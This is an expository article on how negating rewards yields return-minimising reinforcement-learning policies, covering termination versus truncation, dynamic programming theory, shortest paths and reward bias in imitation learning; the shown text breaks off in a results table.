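# Return-Minimising Policies from Negated Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

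## Returns, episodes and the worst policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in a real or simulated environment. After each action it receives a new observation and a number called the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used the method to train robots, language models and programs that play Go and Atari games.

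Nearly all work in reinforcement learning looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward. One can also look for the policy that collects the least in the same environment. The usual method is to reverse the sign of every reward and then run an ordinary training algorithm. In principle, this produces a return-minimising policy, or "minimiser", which has the lowest expected return of any policy. How well this works in practice depends above all on what counts as return and when an episode ends.

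### A robot with four states

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function R that assigns a number to every transition, a starting state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

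In one example, a robot starts in a hall. It can wait, which leaves it in the hall, or walk, which brings it to a ledge. Either action gives a reward of −1. On the ledge it can cross or jump. Crossing takes it to a door with probability 0.8, for a reward of 10, and into a pit with probability 0.2, for a reward of −5. Jumping always lands it in the pit, also for a reward of −5. The door and the pit end the episode, so the robot chooses an action in only two of the four states.

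A policy π assigns each state either a single action for the robot to take (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each action. Running the policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return G of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and J(π) is the expected value of G under π. This notation follows *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which presents a framework for measuring how much two reward functions differ. The discount γ keeps the sum finite even when a trajectory never ends. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so γ = 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance of stopping at every step.

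With γ = 0.9 and an average reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 for crossing, the four deterministic policies have the following returns.

| In the hall | On the ledge | J(π) |
|---|---|---|
| walk | cross | −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3 |
| walk | jump | −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5 |
| wait | cross | −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10 |
| wait | jump | −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10 |

The best policy walks and crosses. The two policies that wait tie for worst, because a robot that never leaves the hall never uses its rule for the ledge. An environment can therefore have several minimisers. Waiting is worse than jumping into the pit because the robot receives −1 at every step in the hall but −5 only once for the pit. Which policy is worst depends on the discount γ. Waiting has a return of −1/(1 − γ) and jumping has −1 − 5γ. The two are equal at γ = 0.8, and for any smaller γ above zero, jumping is the worst policy.

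### Termination and truncation

The episode terminates when the robot reaches the door or the pit. Termination ends an episode as part of the task, and no reward follows it. Murphy models it as a state that leads back to itself forever with reward 0. A robot that waits in the hall never reaches the door or the pit, so an experimenter will eventually have to cut the episode off. Ending an episode with a time limit that is not part of the task is called truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which documents the most common software interface for these environments, explains that without a time limit, an agent could wander in circles forever.

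Termination and truncation both look like the end of a run to the experimenter, but a learning algorithm has to treat them differently. According to *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm should value the future at exactly 0 after a termination. After a truncation, it should add an estimate of the return that would have followed the last state. With a limit of five steps, the waiting robot collects −4.10 before the truncation. An algorithm that treats this truncation as a termination stops at −4.10, so jumping, at −5.5, looks worse than waiting. An algorithm that handles it correctly adds 0.9⁵ × (−10) = −5.90 and gets −10, so waiting looks worse.

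Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect on behaviour with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, a car may cross the line on a course that would wreck it a second later, because the episode ends before the crash. The agent learns to drive as though the race went on if the finish only truncates the episode, which takes some extra time but keeps the car on the track. A time limit can also be part of the task. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classes that case as termination and adds that the state must then include the time remaining, or the Markov assumption fails.

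Programmers confused termination with truncation for years. *OpenAI Gym*, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used a single "done" signal for both until version 0.26. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already shown the problem on a small grid with two goals, where an agent that counted no rewards after the time limit failed to learn the policy that was best without a limit. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a similar failure in fine-tuning a policy that an expert can halt with an emergency stop. When the code marked a stop as termination, the policy learned to put avoiding stops above everything else and its success rate collapsed, even though the fine-tuning reward was always zero.

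### How an algorithm finds a policy, and the worst one

Four policies fit in a table, but in general the number of deterministic policies can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Skalse and colleagues ran tests on random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, which allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic policies. Algorithms avoid enumerating policies by scoring single actions. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and then following a given policy. Q* denotes the Q-values for the best policy.

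Policy iteration, a classic method, alternates between computing the Q-values of the current policy and switching to the action with the highest Q-value in every state. If the robot starts with "wait, jump", waiting in the hall has a Q-value of −10 and walking has −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5, so the policy switches to walking there. On the ledge, it switches from jumping (−5) to crossing (7). This round turns a worst policy into the best one. In the next round, the Q-values in the hall are 3.77 for waiting and 5.3 for walking, so the policy stays the same and the algorithm stops.

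This calculation uses the transition probabilities, which a learning agent normally does not have, so the agent has to try actions and correct its estimates from the results. In Q-learning, for example, the agent moves its estimate for an action towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it tries another to learn how good that action is. In large environments, a neural network stores the estimates or the policy itself. These methods work the same way whatever the rewards represent, so they also work with the negated reward −R.

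A policy π is a minimiser if J(π) is at most J(π′) for every other policy π′, which reverses the condition for an optimal policy. Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, define the matching Q-values as the lowest expected return that can follow each action, and note in a lemma that these equal the optimal Q-values under −R with the sign reversed. Training on −R may not find a minimiser. The found minimum, meaning the return under R of the policy that training produces, can be higher than the true minimum but never lower. If a run settled on the jump, for example, its found minimum would be −5.5, while the true minimum is −10.

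A return-minimising policy is useful mostly because a return on its own has no scale. Skalse and colleagues divide the return that a policy loses by the difference between the highest and lowest J, and the lowest J is the return of a minimiser. For the robot, J ranges from −10 to 5.3. Vora and Zhang instead use the lowest Q-values to rule out actions. They consider an agent that knows how to collect dollars and how to collect euros and must now learn to collect both. The highest and lowest Q-values under each old reward bound the Q-values under the new one, so before it starts to learn, the agent can discard any action whose upper bound lies below the lower bound of an alternative. On a racetrack and a small grid this sped up learning considerably, though less so as transitions became more random. The main experiments used exactly calculated lowest Q-values, so they don't test whether a trained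 minimiser would have been good enough.

### Other policies that do badly

A random policy's return is usually far above the minimum. If the robot picks each action with probability one half, the ledge is worth 1, the average of 7 and −5. The value v of the hall then solves v = −1 + 0.9 × (½v + ½ × 1), which gives v = −1. This is far closer to the best policy's value than to the worst policy's. Similarly, guessing on a true-or-false test earns half marks on average, and scoring zero requires knowing the answers. An untrained policy may not act randomly, because a neural network with random initial weights may happen to favour the same action everywhere. Its return can then fall anywhere in the range, depending on the action.

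Some methods lower the return on purpose, but only to a chosen level. In *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change to a trained policy that brings its return to a target, to show a user what makes the policy better or worse. Their objective adds the distance between J(π) and the target to a KL penalty for moving the policy's output distribution away from a reference policy's. On CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, they took a policy with a return of 500, set a target of 50 and got 56.4. If the return falls below the target, the gradient changes sign and raises it again. They prove that with the target at the maximum possible return, their method becomes ordinary policy optimisation. By the same algebra, a target at or below the true minimum would turn it into minimisation under a KL penalty, although setting the target exactly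 at the minimum would require already knowing the minimum.

The term "negative policy" is even more easily confused with a return-minimising policy. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean a language model's own distribution of answers to a mathematics question, restricted to the wrong ones. If a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, one wrong answer 30 per cent and another 10 per cent, its negative policy gives the two wrong answers 75 and 25 per cent of the time. The model's full distribution is a weighted mix of its right and wrong parts, so fitting the wrong part to observed mistakes also improves the right part, which is the purpose of the method.

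When a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, an answer drawn from the negative policy scores 0. No policy can score lower, so the negative policy happens to be a minimiser in this case. With graded rewards it no longer is, because the method weights each answer by one minus its reward. For three equally likely answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative policy earns about 0.29 on average, whereas a minimiser always gives the last answer and earns 0.1.

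An adversary interferes with an agent that is still trying to do well, whereas a minimiser is itself an agent that does badly in an unchanged environment. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) studies adversaries that distort what the agent observes. In one of its examples, the agent has two ways to respond, and the adversary chooses its distortions so that the better of the two is worth as little as possible. The resulting value, ¼, is a minimum over the adversary's choices of a maximum over the agent's. A minimiser's return involves no such maximum because no agent in the problem is trying to maximise return.

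Knowing the worst policy is not enough to determine the best attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) gives a case with three actions, each of which ends the episode, and an attacker who can shift only a little of the victim's probability. If, for example, the actions have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 and the victim chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected return is 6.5. An attacker can move the victim towards the worst policy by shifting 0.1 of probability to the worst action from either of the other two. Taking it from the middle action lowers the return to 6.0, while taking it from the best action lowers it to 5.5, which is twice the reduction.

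In robust control, "worst" refers to the circumstances the agent faces. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes worst-case control, in which the agent maximises its return in the least favourable scenario. Robust MDPs, the setting of *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), apply a similar idea to uncertain transition probabilities. The resulting policy is cautious and can be quite good.

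### Low return and harm

The worst policy is the most harmful one only if R measures harm. If the pit destroys the robot, most people would call the jump the harmful choice, yet at γ = 0.9 the minimiser stands in the hall and does nothing. Skalse and colleagues use a simulated arm called Reacher, whose reward depends on the distance from the arm's tip to a target, with a penalty for large actions. The reward does not account for damage to anything near the arm. A minimiser of that reward would keep the tip far from the target and move with needless force.

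The most harmful policy can even be the one with the highest return. Murphy repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent that earns reward for every paper clip it makes and, with no other constraint, turns the whole world into a paper-clip factory. The policy with the lowest return in this example makes no paper clips.

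## Minimising as maximising the negated reward: the proof and its conditions

The argument for training on the negated reward is short. Fix a policy π and write J(π; R) for its expected return under R. Changing the reward does not change what happens when an agent follows π, so every trajectory keeps its probability. Only the score changes, and it changes sign, because Σₜ γᵗ(−R) = −Σₜ γᵗR. The average of the negated scores is the negated average, so

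J(π; −R) = −J(π; R) for every policy π.

Now suppose π is a minimiser, so that J(π; R) ≤ J(π′; R) for every other policy π′. Multiplying both sides by −1 turns the inequality round and gives J(π; −R) ≥ J(π′; −R). The minimisers under R are therefore exactly the maximisers under −R, and

min J(π; R) = −max J(π; −R),

where both extremes run over the same set of policies. If returns approach a lowest value that no policy attains, the same argument works with an infimum and a supremum.

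For the robot in the hall, the four returns become −5.3, 5.5, 10 and 10 under −R. An ordinary algorithm picks one of the two policies that wait, which both have a return of 10, so the minimum return under R is −10.

The proof requires J to be linear in the reward. The mean return minus its variance, for example, is not linear, because negating R reverses the sign of the mean but leaves the variance unchanged. Maximising this objective with the negated reward therefore produces a policy with a low and steady return under R, which is not the policy that scores worst on the original objective.

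### The same step in the Bellman equation

Learning algorithms don't compare whole policies. Most of them rely on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the lowest value V that any policy can reach from a state s, the equation is

V(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where P gives the transition probabilities and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Since −min(x, y) = max(−x, −y), multiplying by −1 gives

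−V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [−R(s, a, s′) + γ(−V(s′))].

This is the Bellman optimality equation for −R, with −V as the unknown. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, it has only one bounded solution, because applying the right-hand side to two bounded guesses multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. So −V is the optimal value under −R. This is Vora and Zhang's lemma, stated in terms of states instead of actions.

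A programmer can therefore replace "max" with "min" in the code or negate the reward and leave the code alone. The two versions match step for step if the starting estimates also change sign. Most implementations start near zero, where changing the sign makes little difference.

### What has to stay the same

Both sides of the identity must refer to the same environment, with the same transition probabilities and termination rules. If a simulator ends an episode when the score drops below a threshold, and the programmer negates the score before that check, the agent trains in a different environment and its return has no fixed relation to the minimum under R.

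The discount can determine which policy is worst, as it did for the robot. The starting state also affects the returns, which would range from −5 to 7 instead of from −10 to 5.3 if the robot started on the ledge. A small neural network may be unable to represent the worst policy, in which case the identity applies only to the lowest return among the policies it can represent.

Finally, the returns must be well defined. If no reward is larger than M in absolute value and γ is below 1, every return lies between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ). Without discounting there is no such bound, and the sum may not converge. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration*, first defines the total as a limit superior, the highest value that the running total keeps coming close to. This is 1 for the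 original sequence. The negated sequence has a running total that alternates between −1 and 0, so its limit superior is 0 instead of −1, and the identity fails.

Yu rules out such cases with a finiteness condition. When we minimise a total, its negative terms alone must have a finite expected sum under every policy and from every starting state. The running total then has a limit, possibly +∞, and it no longer matters whether we take the limit before or after changing signs.

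### Shortest paths and endless ones

Consider a maze in which every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal terminates the episode, and γ = 1. The return is minus the number of steps, so the best policy takes the shortest path. If that path has 10 steps, its return is −10. Under −R, every step has a reward of +1, so the return of an agent that never reaches the goal grows without limit. The maximum return under −R is therefore +∞, and the minimum under R is −∞. The identity still holds, but it gives no finite minimum to use as the bottom of a scale.

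When the minimum is −∞, expected return also fails to distinguish some bad policies from worse ones. A policy that reaches the goal in all but one of a million episodes, and gets stuck forever in that one, has an expected return of −∞, the same as a policy that never moves. Even terminating with probability one doesn't guarantee a finite expected return. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) point out in *J-P* that such a process can still take infinitely long on average, and give a simple random walk on a line as an example.

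Discounting makes the return finite again. With γ = 0.99, never reaching the goal has a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, and the shortest path has about −9.6. But the figure of −100 depends on the discount as much as on the maze, since γ = 0.999 would make it −1,000. Discounting also makes large differences in duration hard to see in the return. A policy that needs 500 steps gets about −99.3, barely better than one that never reaches the goal.

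The same asymmetry appears in ordinary graphs. Suppose a graph has edges of length 2 from A to B, 1 from B back to A, 4 from A to the goal and 1 from B to the goal. The shortest route from A to the goal goes through B and has length 3. There is no longest route, because each round trip between A and B adds another 3. Bertsekas (2015) notes in *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* that if every cycle has positive length, a policy that never terminates has infinite cost, so someone minimising distance can ignore cycles.

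Removing the road from B to A leaves two routes, of lengths 3 and 4. A shortest-path algorithm that accepts negative lengths will then find the longer route if we negate the distances. Forbidding the traveller to visit a place twice would also make the answer finite, but the legal moves would then depend on the places already visited. The state would have to include a list of those places, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the size of the graph. No efficient algorithm is known for this version, whereas shortest paths with positive distances are easy to compute.

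### Positive and negative dynamic programming

In the 1960s, David Blackwell and his doctoral student Strauch studied dynamic programming, the family of methods that solve the Bellman equation, for undiscounted problems in which all rewards have the same sign. Blackwell studied rewards of zero or more, and Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, studied rewards of zero or less. Both maximised the total reward. Minimising non-negative rewards is the same as maximising their negations, which are non-positive, so Strauch's theory covers it. Likewise, Blackwell's theory covers minimising non-positive rewards. The names are reversed in work that uses costs instead of rewards, so Yu's "positive costs model" is Strauch's negative case.

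A two-state problem that Bertsekas uses shows why the sign matters. In the first state, an agent can stay and receive a reward of 0, or leave, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The lowest possible return is 0, from staying forever, and the highest is 1, from leaving at any time.

For the minimum, the Bellman equation in the first state is V = min(V, 1). Every number from 0 to 1 solves it, and the correct answer is the smallest, 0. Value iteration, which puts a guess into the right-hand side and repeats the calculation with the result, gives 0 if it starts at 0 but stays at 1 if it starts at 1. Policy iteration can also get stuck. Under the policy that leaves, the state has a value of 1, so staying one more step also appears to be worth 1, and the algorithm finds no improvement from switching.

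For the maximum, the equation is V = max(V, 1), and every number from 1 upwards solves it. Value iteration from 0 reaches the correct value of 1 in one step, but this value alone doesn't determine a good policy, because staying and leaving again look equally good. An agent that breaks the tie by always staying never collects the reward and gets 0. This can't happen in the minimisation problem. Once the agent knows the correct value of 0, staying is clearly better than leaving, and Bertsekas lists as a standard result that any policy that always picks the action that looks best under the correct values is optimal in that problem.

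The following table gives the general guarantees for γ = 1.

| | Minimising R when all rewards are ≥ 0 | Minimising R when all rewards are ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent problem | Maximising −R ≤ 0 (Strauch, negative) | Maximising −R ≥ 0 (Blackwell, positive) |
| Possible minimum | From 0 to +∞ | From −∞ to 0 |
| Stationary minimiser | Exists if every state has finitely many actions | May not exist if there are infinitely many states |
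| Value iteration from zero | Converges if every state has finitely many actions; otherwise it can fail | Converges |
| Solutions of the Bellman equation | Correct value is the smallest non-negative solution | Correct value is the largest non-positive solution |

A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, regardless of history. For the left-hand column, Batz and colleagues prove that a single stationary policy attains the minimum from every state, for countably many states and even if some rewards are infinite. The result for the right-hand column is weaker, because the maximum may not be attained. In one of their examples, which can be pictured as an endless ladder, an agent on each rung can either climb for no reward or take a reward and finish, and the reward grows with every rung. Finishing on a higher rung always gives more, and climbing forever gives nothing, so no policy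 attains the maximum. If the rewards are negated, no policy attains the minimum.

Later work measured how close stationary policies come to optimal in the positive case. In a 1967 paper that Peerzada (2024) reviews in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell showed that some stationary policies are nearly optimal in a weak sense when the optimal return is bounded. He also gave a counterexample to the stronger guarantee he had hoped to carry over from discounted problems. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved that for any factor λ below 1, some stationary policy achieves at least λ times the best return from almost every starting state. If the states are countable and an optimal policy exists, then a stationary optimal policy also exists. Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, credits this result to Blackwell and extends it to more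 general state spaces.

Value iteration from zero can fail without the condition of finitely many actions in the left-hand column. In another of Bertsekas's examples, the state is a number x ≥ 0. The agent can stop at a cost of 1, or move up by any positive amount at a cost of x. Starting at x = 0, the first move has zero cost and can be arbitrarily small, so the agent can keep the total cost over any fixed number of steps as close to zero as it likes. Value iteration from zero therefore assigns this state a cost of 0 at every iteration. Over unlimited time, however, the small costs of moving add up to infinity, so the true minimum is 1, the cost of stopping. *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming* repairs the method by continuing the iteration beyond the ordinary infinite sequence of steps, but this is an existence result, not a procedure a computer could run.

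Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* covers positive and negative rewards in separate sections. According to Batz and colleagues, it characterises the optimal value as the least solution in both cases but requires rewards and expected values to be finite. Its "positive bounded" models also allow some negative rewards. As Yu describes them, every state must have at least one action with a nonnegative reward, and the positive rewards must have a finite expected sum under every policy.

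Once rewards have mixed signs, value iteration from zero can fail even with finitely many states and actions, as Yu reports. Suppose an agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or pay a deposit of 1 and get 2 back on the next and final step. Paying the deposit gives a total of 1, so the minimum is 0, from waiting forever. But over any fixed number of steps, the lowest total is −1, because the agent can pay on the last step, too late to get the 2 back. Value iteration from zero therefore converges to −1, a return that no policy has.

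### Stochastic shortest paths

In a stochastic shortest path problem, an agent heads for a goal through random transitions, and rewards can have either sign. A policy is "proper" if it reaches the goal with probability one from every state. Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1991 that, with finitely many states and actions, two conditions guarantee that the Bellman equation has a single solution, that value iteration converges to it from any starting guess, and that some proper stationary policy is optimal. The conditions are that at least one stationary policy is proper and that every improper one has a return of −∞ from at least one state.

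The maze with a reward of −1 per step meets both conditions. The negated maze fails the second, because an agent that never reaches the goal now earns a return of +∞. In general, R and −R can both satisfy the conditions only if every stationary policy is proper, since an endless loop cannot drive the return to −∞ under both R and −R. Negating the reward would therefore be safe in a maze where the agent cannot avoid the goal, but not in most mazes, where it can walk into a wall forever.

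This also explains why negating the rewards causes so little trouble in discounted problems. In the standard conversion, which Yu describes, every step leads with probability 1 − γ to an added state that ends the episode with no further reward. The undiscounted return in the new problem equals the discounted return in the old one. Every policy then terminates with probability one and is therefore proper, and if the rewards are bounded, the values are finite for both the original and the negated rewards.

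A researcher could also forbid improper policies. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* studies this restriction for non-negative costs, and the 2017 paper distinguishes the lowest cost over all policies from the lowest cost over proper ones. In the choice between staying and leaving, these are 0 and 1, the two ends of the interval of solutions. But forbidding improper policies does not solve the problem in the negated maze. Each proper policy there has a finite return, but the returns have no upper limit because an agent can wander for any length of time before heading to the goal.

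### Minimum and maximum in model checkers

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that verify systems with both random events and free choices, such as communication protocols. They routinely compute both minimum and maximum expected rewards, since an engineer may want to know the shortest and longest expected delays. They usually calculate the two separately, without negating the reward.

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes the first step in computing the maximum or minimum reward collected on the way to a target. The program analyses the graph of possible transitions to find the states that reach the target with probability one. For a maximum, every strategy must reach the target from such a state, because a single strategy that may miss it would make the answer infinite, whereas a minimum requires only one successful strategy. This check detects the problem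 with the negated maze before value iteration, which could otherwise run forever.

The proof relies on a convention about runs that miss the target. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) assigns these runs a reward of ∞, regardless of what they collected. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) defines the expected reward only for strategies that reach the target with probability one. The two conventions give different results for a choice between staying, with a reward of 0, and leaving, with a reward of 1.

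| Treatment of runs that never leave | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the rewards, which gives 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count them as ∞ (*Optimistic Value Iteration*) | 1 | ∞ |
| Allow only strategies that leave with probability one (*Sound Value Iteration*) | 1 | 1 |

The sign identity holds in the first and third rows. It fails in the second if the ∞ stays positive when the rewards change sign. The new minimum is then −1, the reward for leaving, while the old maximum was ∞. Anyone comparing a model checker's minimum with a trained agent's return therefore needs to know which convention the checker follows.

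Model checkers can also bound the error of their answers, which ordinary reinforcement learning cannot easily do. For non-negative rewards, Batz and colleagues show that value iteration from zero approaches both the minimum and the maximum from below, so every intermediate result is a lower bound. To find an upper bound, one can guess a value for each state and apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once. If no value increases, the guess is at least as high as the true value in every state. Both bounds require known transition probabilities.

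### When discounted and total return disagree

Many researchers train on the discounted return but report the undiscounted total. A policy that is worst by one measure need not be worst by the other. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove that both measures rank policies in the same order if transitions are deterministic, every step has the same reward c, and termination is worth 0. This holds for positive and negative c, so it covers a deterministic maze and the same maze with its rewards negated.

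When episode lengths are random, the discounted return and the total reward can rank policies differently. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99. One policy always takes 100 steps to reach the goal. Another takes 1 step with probability 0.9 and 2,000 steps with probability 0.1. The second has the lower expected total, about −201 against −100. But its expected discounted return is higher, about −10.9 against −63.4, because discounting shrinks the return of a 2,000-step episode from −2,000 to about −100. An agent trained to minimise the discounted return would therefore choose the first policy, even though the second is slower on average.

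Yin and colleagues also give a three-state example in which the two measures disagree completely. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2, each for a reward of −1. In state 2, it can return to state 1 for a reward of γ or finish in state 3 for a reward of −1. The returns from state 1 are as follows.

| In state 1 | In state 2 | Discounted return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | either action | −1/(1 − γ) | −∞ |
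| move | go back | −1 | −∞ |
| move | finish | −1 − γ | −2 |

Moving back and forth has the highest discounted return. Each reward of γ comes one step before the next reward of −1, which is therefore discounted by one more factor of γ, so the two cancel, leaving only the first −1. Without discounting, every round trip loses 1 − γ, and the total return falls without limit. The policy that maximises the discounted return therefore minimises the total return, although the policies that stay in state 1 minimise it too.

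Yin and colleagues stress that this happens however close γ is to 1. That is true of their example, but only because one of its rewards is γ itself. If the reward for going back is fixed at 0.9, moving back and forth is best at γ = 0.9, but finishing is best under both measures once γ exceeds about 0.966. With fixed rewards, then, raising γ removes this particular conflict, although the loss per round trip can be so small that the necessary γ is impractically close to 1.

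## How the end of an episode changes meaning under negation

Ending an episode is equivalent to entering an absorbing state, where the reward is 0 forever. Stopping therefore has a value of 0, and an agent that can influence when the episode ends compares this with the value of continuing. Negating the reward changes the sign of every other value but leaves 0 unchanged, so if continuing was better than stopping, it is now worse.

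Suppose an agent receives +1 at every step and can stop after any step, with γ = 0.99. Continuing forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while stopping after one step gives 1, so the maximiser continues forever and the minimiser stops after one step. If every step gives −1 instead, as in the maze, both returns change sign and the minimiser never stops. A minimiser may therefore end the episode as soon as it can or avoid ending it at all, depending on the sign of the rewards it would receive by continuing.

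Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an agent that an outside observer can halt, such as a self-driving car with a nervous passenger. Every action adds to a hidden cost, and the probability of a halt rises with the accumulated cost. After a halt, the agent stays in a state with reward 0 until the time runs out. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a halt can never increase the return, and the maximiser learns to keep the passenger calm. A minimiser of the same reward would drive in whatever way alarms the passenger most, to bring about a halt as early as possible, although the reward contains no term for alarm.

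Simulated driving often has the same structure without a passenger. *ReBound* (2026) points out that if a collision ends the episode, Q-learning estimates the return only up to the first collision. When progress along the road earns positive reward, a return-minimising policy in such a simulator will crash as soon as it can. This is correct for the simulator, but it may not show the experimenter what they wanted to know about bad driving.

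### Adding a constant to every reward

Because 0 is a fixed reference point, adding the same constant to every reward is not always harmless. If an episode lasts T steps, adding c to each reward changes its return by

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or by cT without discounting. When all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was from best to worst. When lengths vary, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

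For the robot in the hall from the first section, with γ = 0.9, walking and then crossing or jumping takes two steps, so adding a constant c to every reward adds 1.9c to the return. Waiting never ends the episode, so the constant adds 10c.

| Constant added | Walk, cross | Walk, jump | Wait | Best policy | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | −5.5 | −10 | cross | wait |
| 1 | 7.2 | −3.6 | 0 | cross | jump |
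| 2 | 9.1 | −1.7 | 10 | wait | jump |

The worst policy changes once c exceeds about 0.56, and the best policy changes once c exceeds about 1.89. If the robot also received c at every step after reaching the door or the pit, all the returns would rise by 10c and the policies' ranking would stay the same.

When a reward R lies between 0 and 1, replacing it with 1 − R instead of −R keeps the rewards from going negative but adds 1 at every step. If every step has a reward of 0.5, an agent maximising −R should end the episode as soon as it can, while one maximising 1 − R should never end it. Maximising −R minimises the original return, but maximising 1 − R does so only if all episodes have the same length.

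Experiments in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) suggest that adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy, although the paper assumes that it does not. In one task, an agent balances a double pendulum on a cart, earning at most 10 per step, and the episode ends if the pendulum falls. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was positive, and trained 12 agents for 2,000 episodes each. With an algorithm based on soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous control, the average return on the original scale dropped from 8,662 to 35.5, which means the pendulum fell after roughly four steps.

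These agents seem to have solved the problem they were given, although Kobayashi blames the algorithm's assumption that the value after a fall is 0, which is too generous when all other rewards are negative. The best balancing agents in the study earned about 9,358 over the task's usual 1,000 steps, an average of 0.64 per step below the maximum. After the subtraction, balancing forever gives a return of about −64 at γ = 0.99, whereas falling within four steps gives about −4.5, so the subtraction made falling the best policy. Negating the original reward would also make falling the best policy, but in that case it would be the right answer.

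A physical robot behaved similarly. It hung from a bar and had to swing with all its joints moving together, and its reward was always negative. The episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after failure was set to 0, the robot learned to exceed this limit as fast as possible. This is the expected result, because continuing could only add negative reward, though Kobayashi ran only three trials per method.

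Adding a constant to every reward can impair learning even when episodes have a fixed length and the ranking of policies stays the same. Episodes of Reacher, a simulated arm task, normally last 50 steps regardless of what the arm does. Adding 10 to every reward lowered the same algorithm's final return from −6.3 to −15.2, measured on the original scale. Kobayashi used an older software interface that reported the time limit as a termination, and suggests that the agent kept exploring after it had reached the target. The size of the constant probably mattered too. A good episode totals about −6 on the original scale, so after adding 10 per step the neural network has to detect small differences between very large values.

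### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

The clearest experiments on the sign of the reward come from adversarial imitation learning, which does not use a hand-written reward function. A classifier called the discriminator learns to estimate the probability D that an action came from an expert's demonstrations instead of from the agent. The agent's reward increases with D, so the agent is rewarded for resembling the expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known method, commonly uses either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative.

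The sign of the reward matters a great deal when episodes can end early. An untrained discriminator that always outputs 0.5 gives +0.69 at every step under the first formula and −0.69 under the second. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested the positive version on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The agent saw no demonstrations and its reward never varied, yet it reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. It collected reward for as long as it stayed upright, which is much of what the task requires.

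The same positive reward encourages delay in a task that the agent should finish quickly. In their example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, while another agent goes back to the first state once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator that compares the two gives a reward of about 0.30 for each move from the first state to the second, 0.48 for reaching the goal, and close to 0 for going back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so the agent gets a higher return by looping back than by copying the expert exactly.

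Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out when looping forever gives a higher return than finishing the episode. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives r for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, finishing gives a return of r. Alternating forever between a wrong action and a right one gives γr + γ³r + …, or γr/(1 − γ²), which is larger than r whenever γ exceeds about 0.618 and about 50 times as large at γ = 0.99.

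They then tested both signs on five small grid worlds, some of which can end without success. In GoToDoor, for example, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The success rates below come from three training runs with 20 episodes each. The last column uses log D − log(1 − D), a "neutral" reward that can take either sign.

| Grid world | What ends the episode | Always +0.69 | Always −0.69 | −log(1 − D), trained | log D, trained | Neutral, trained |
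|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | the goal | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
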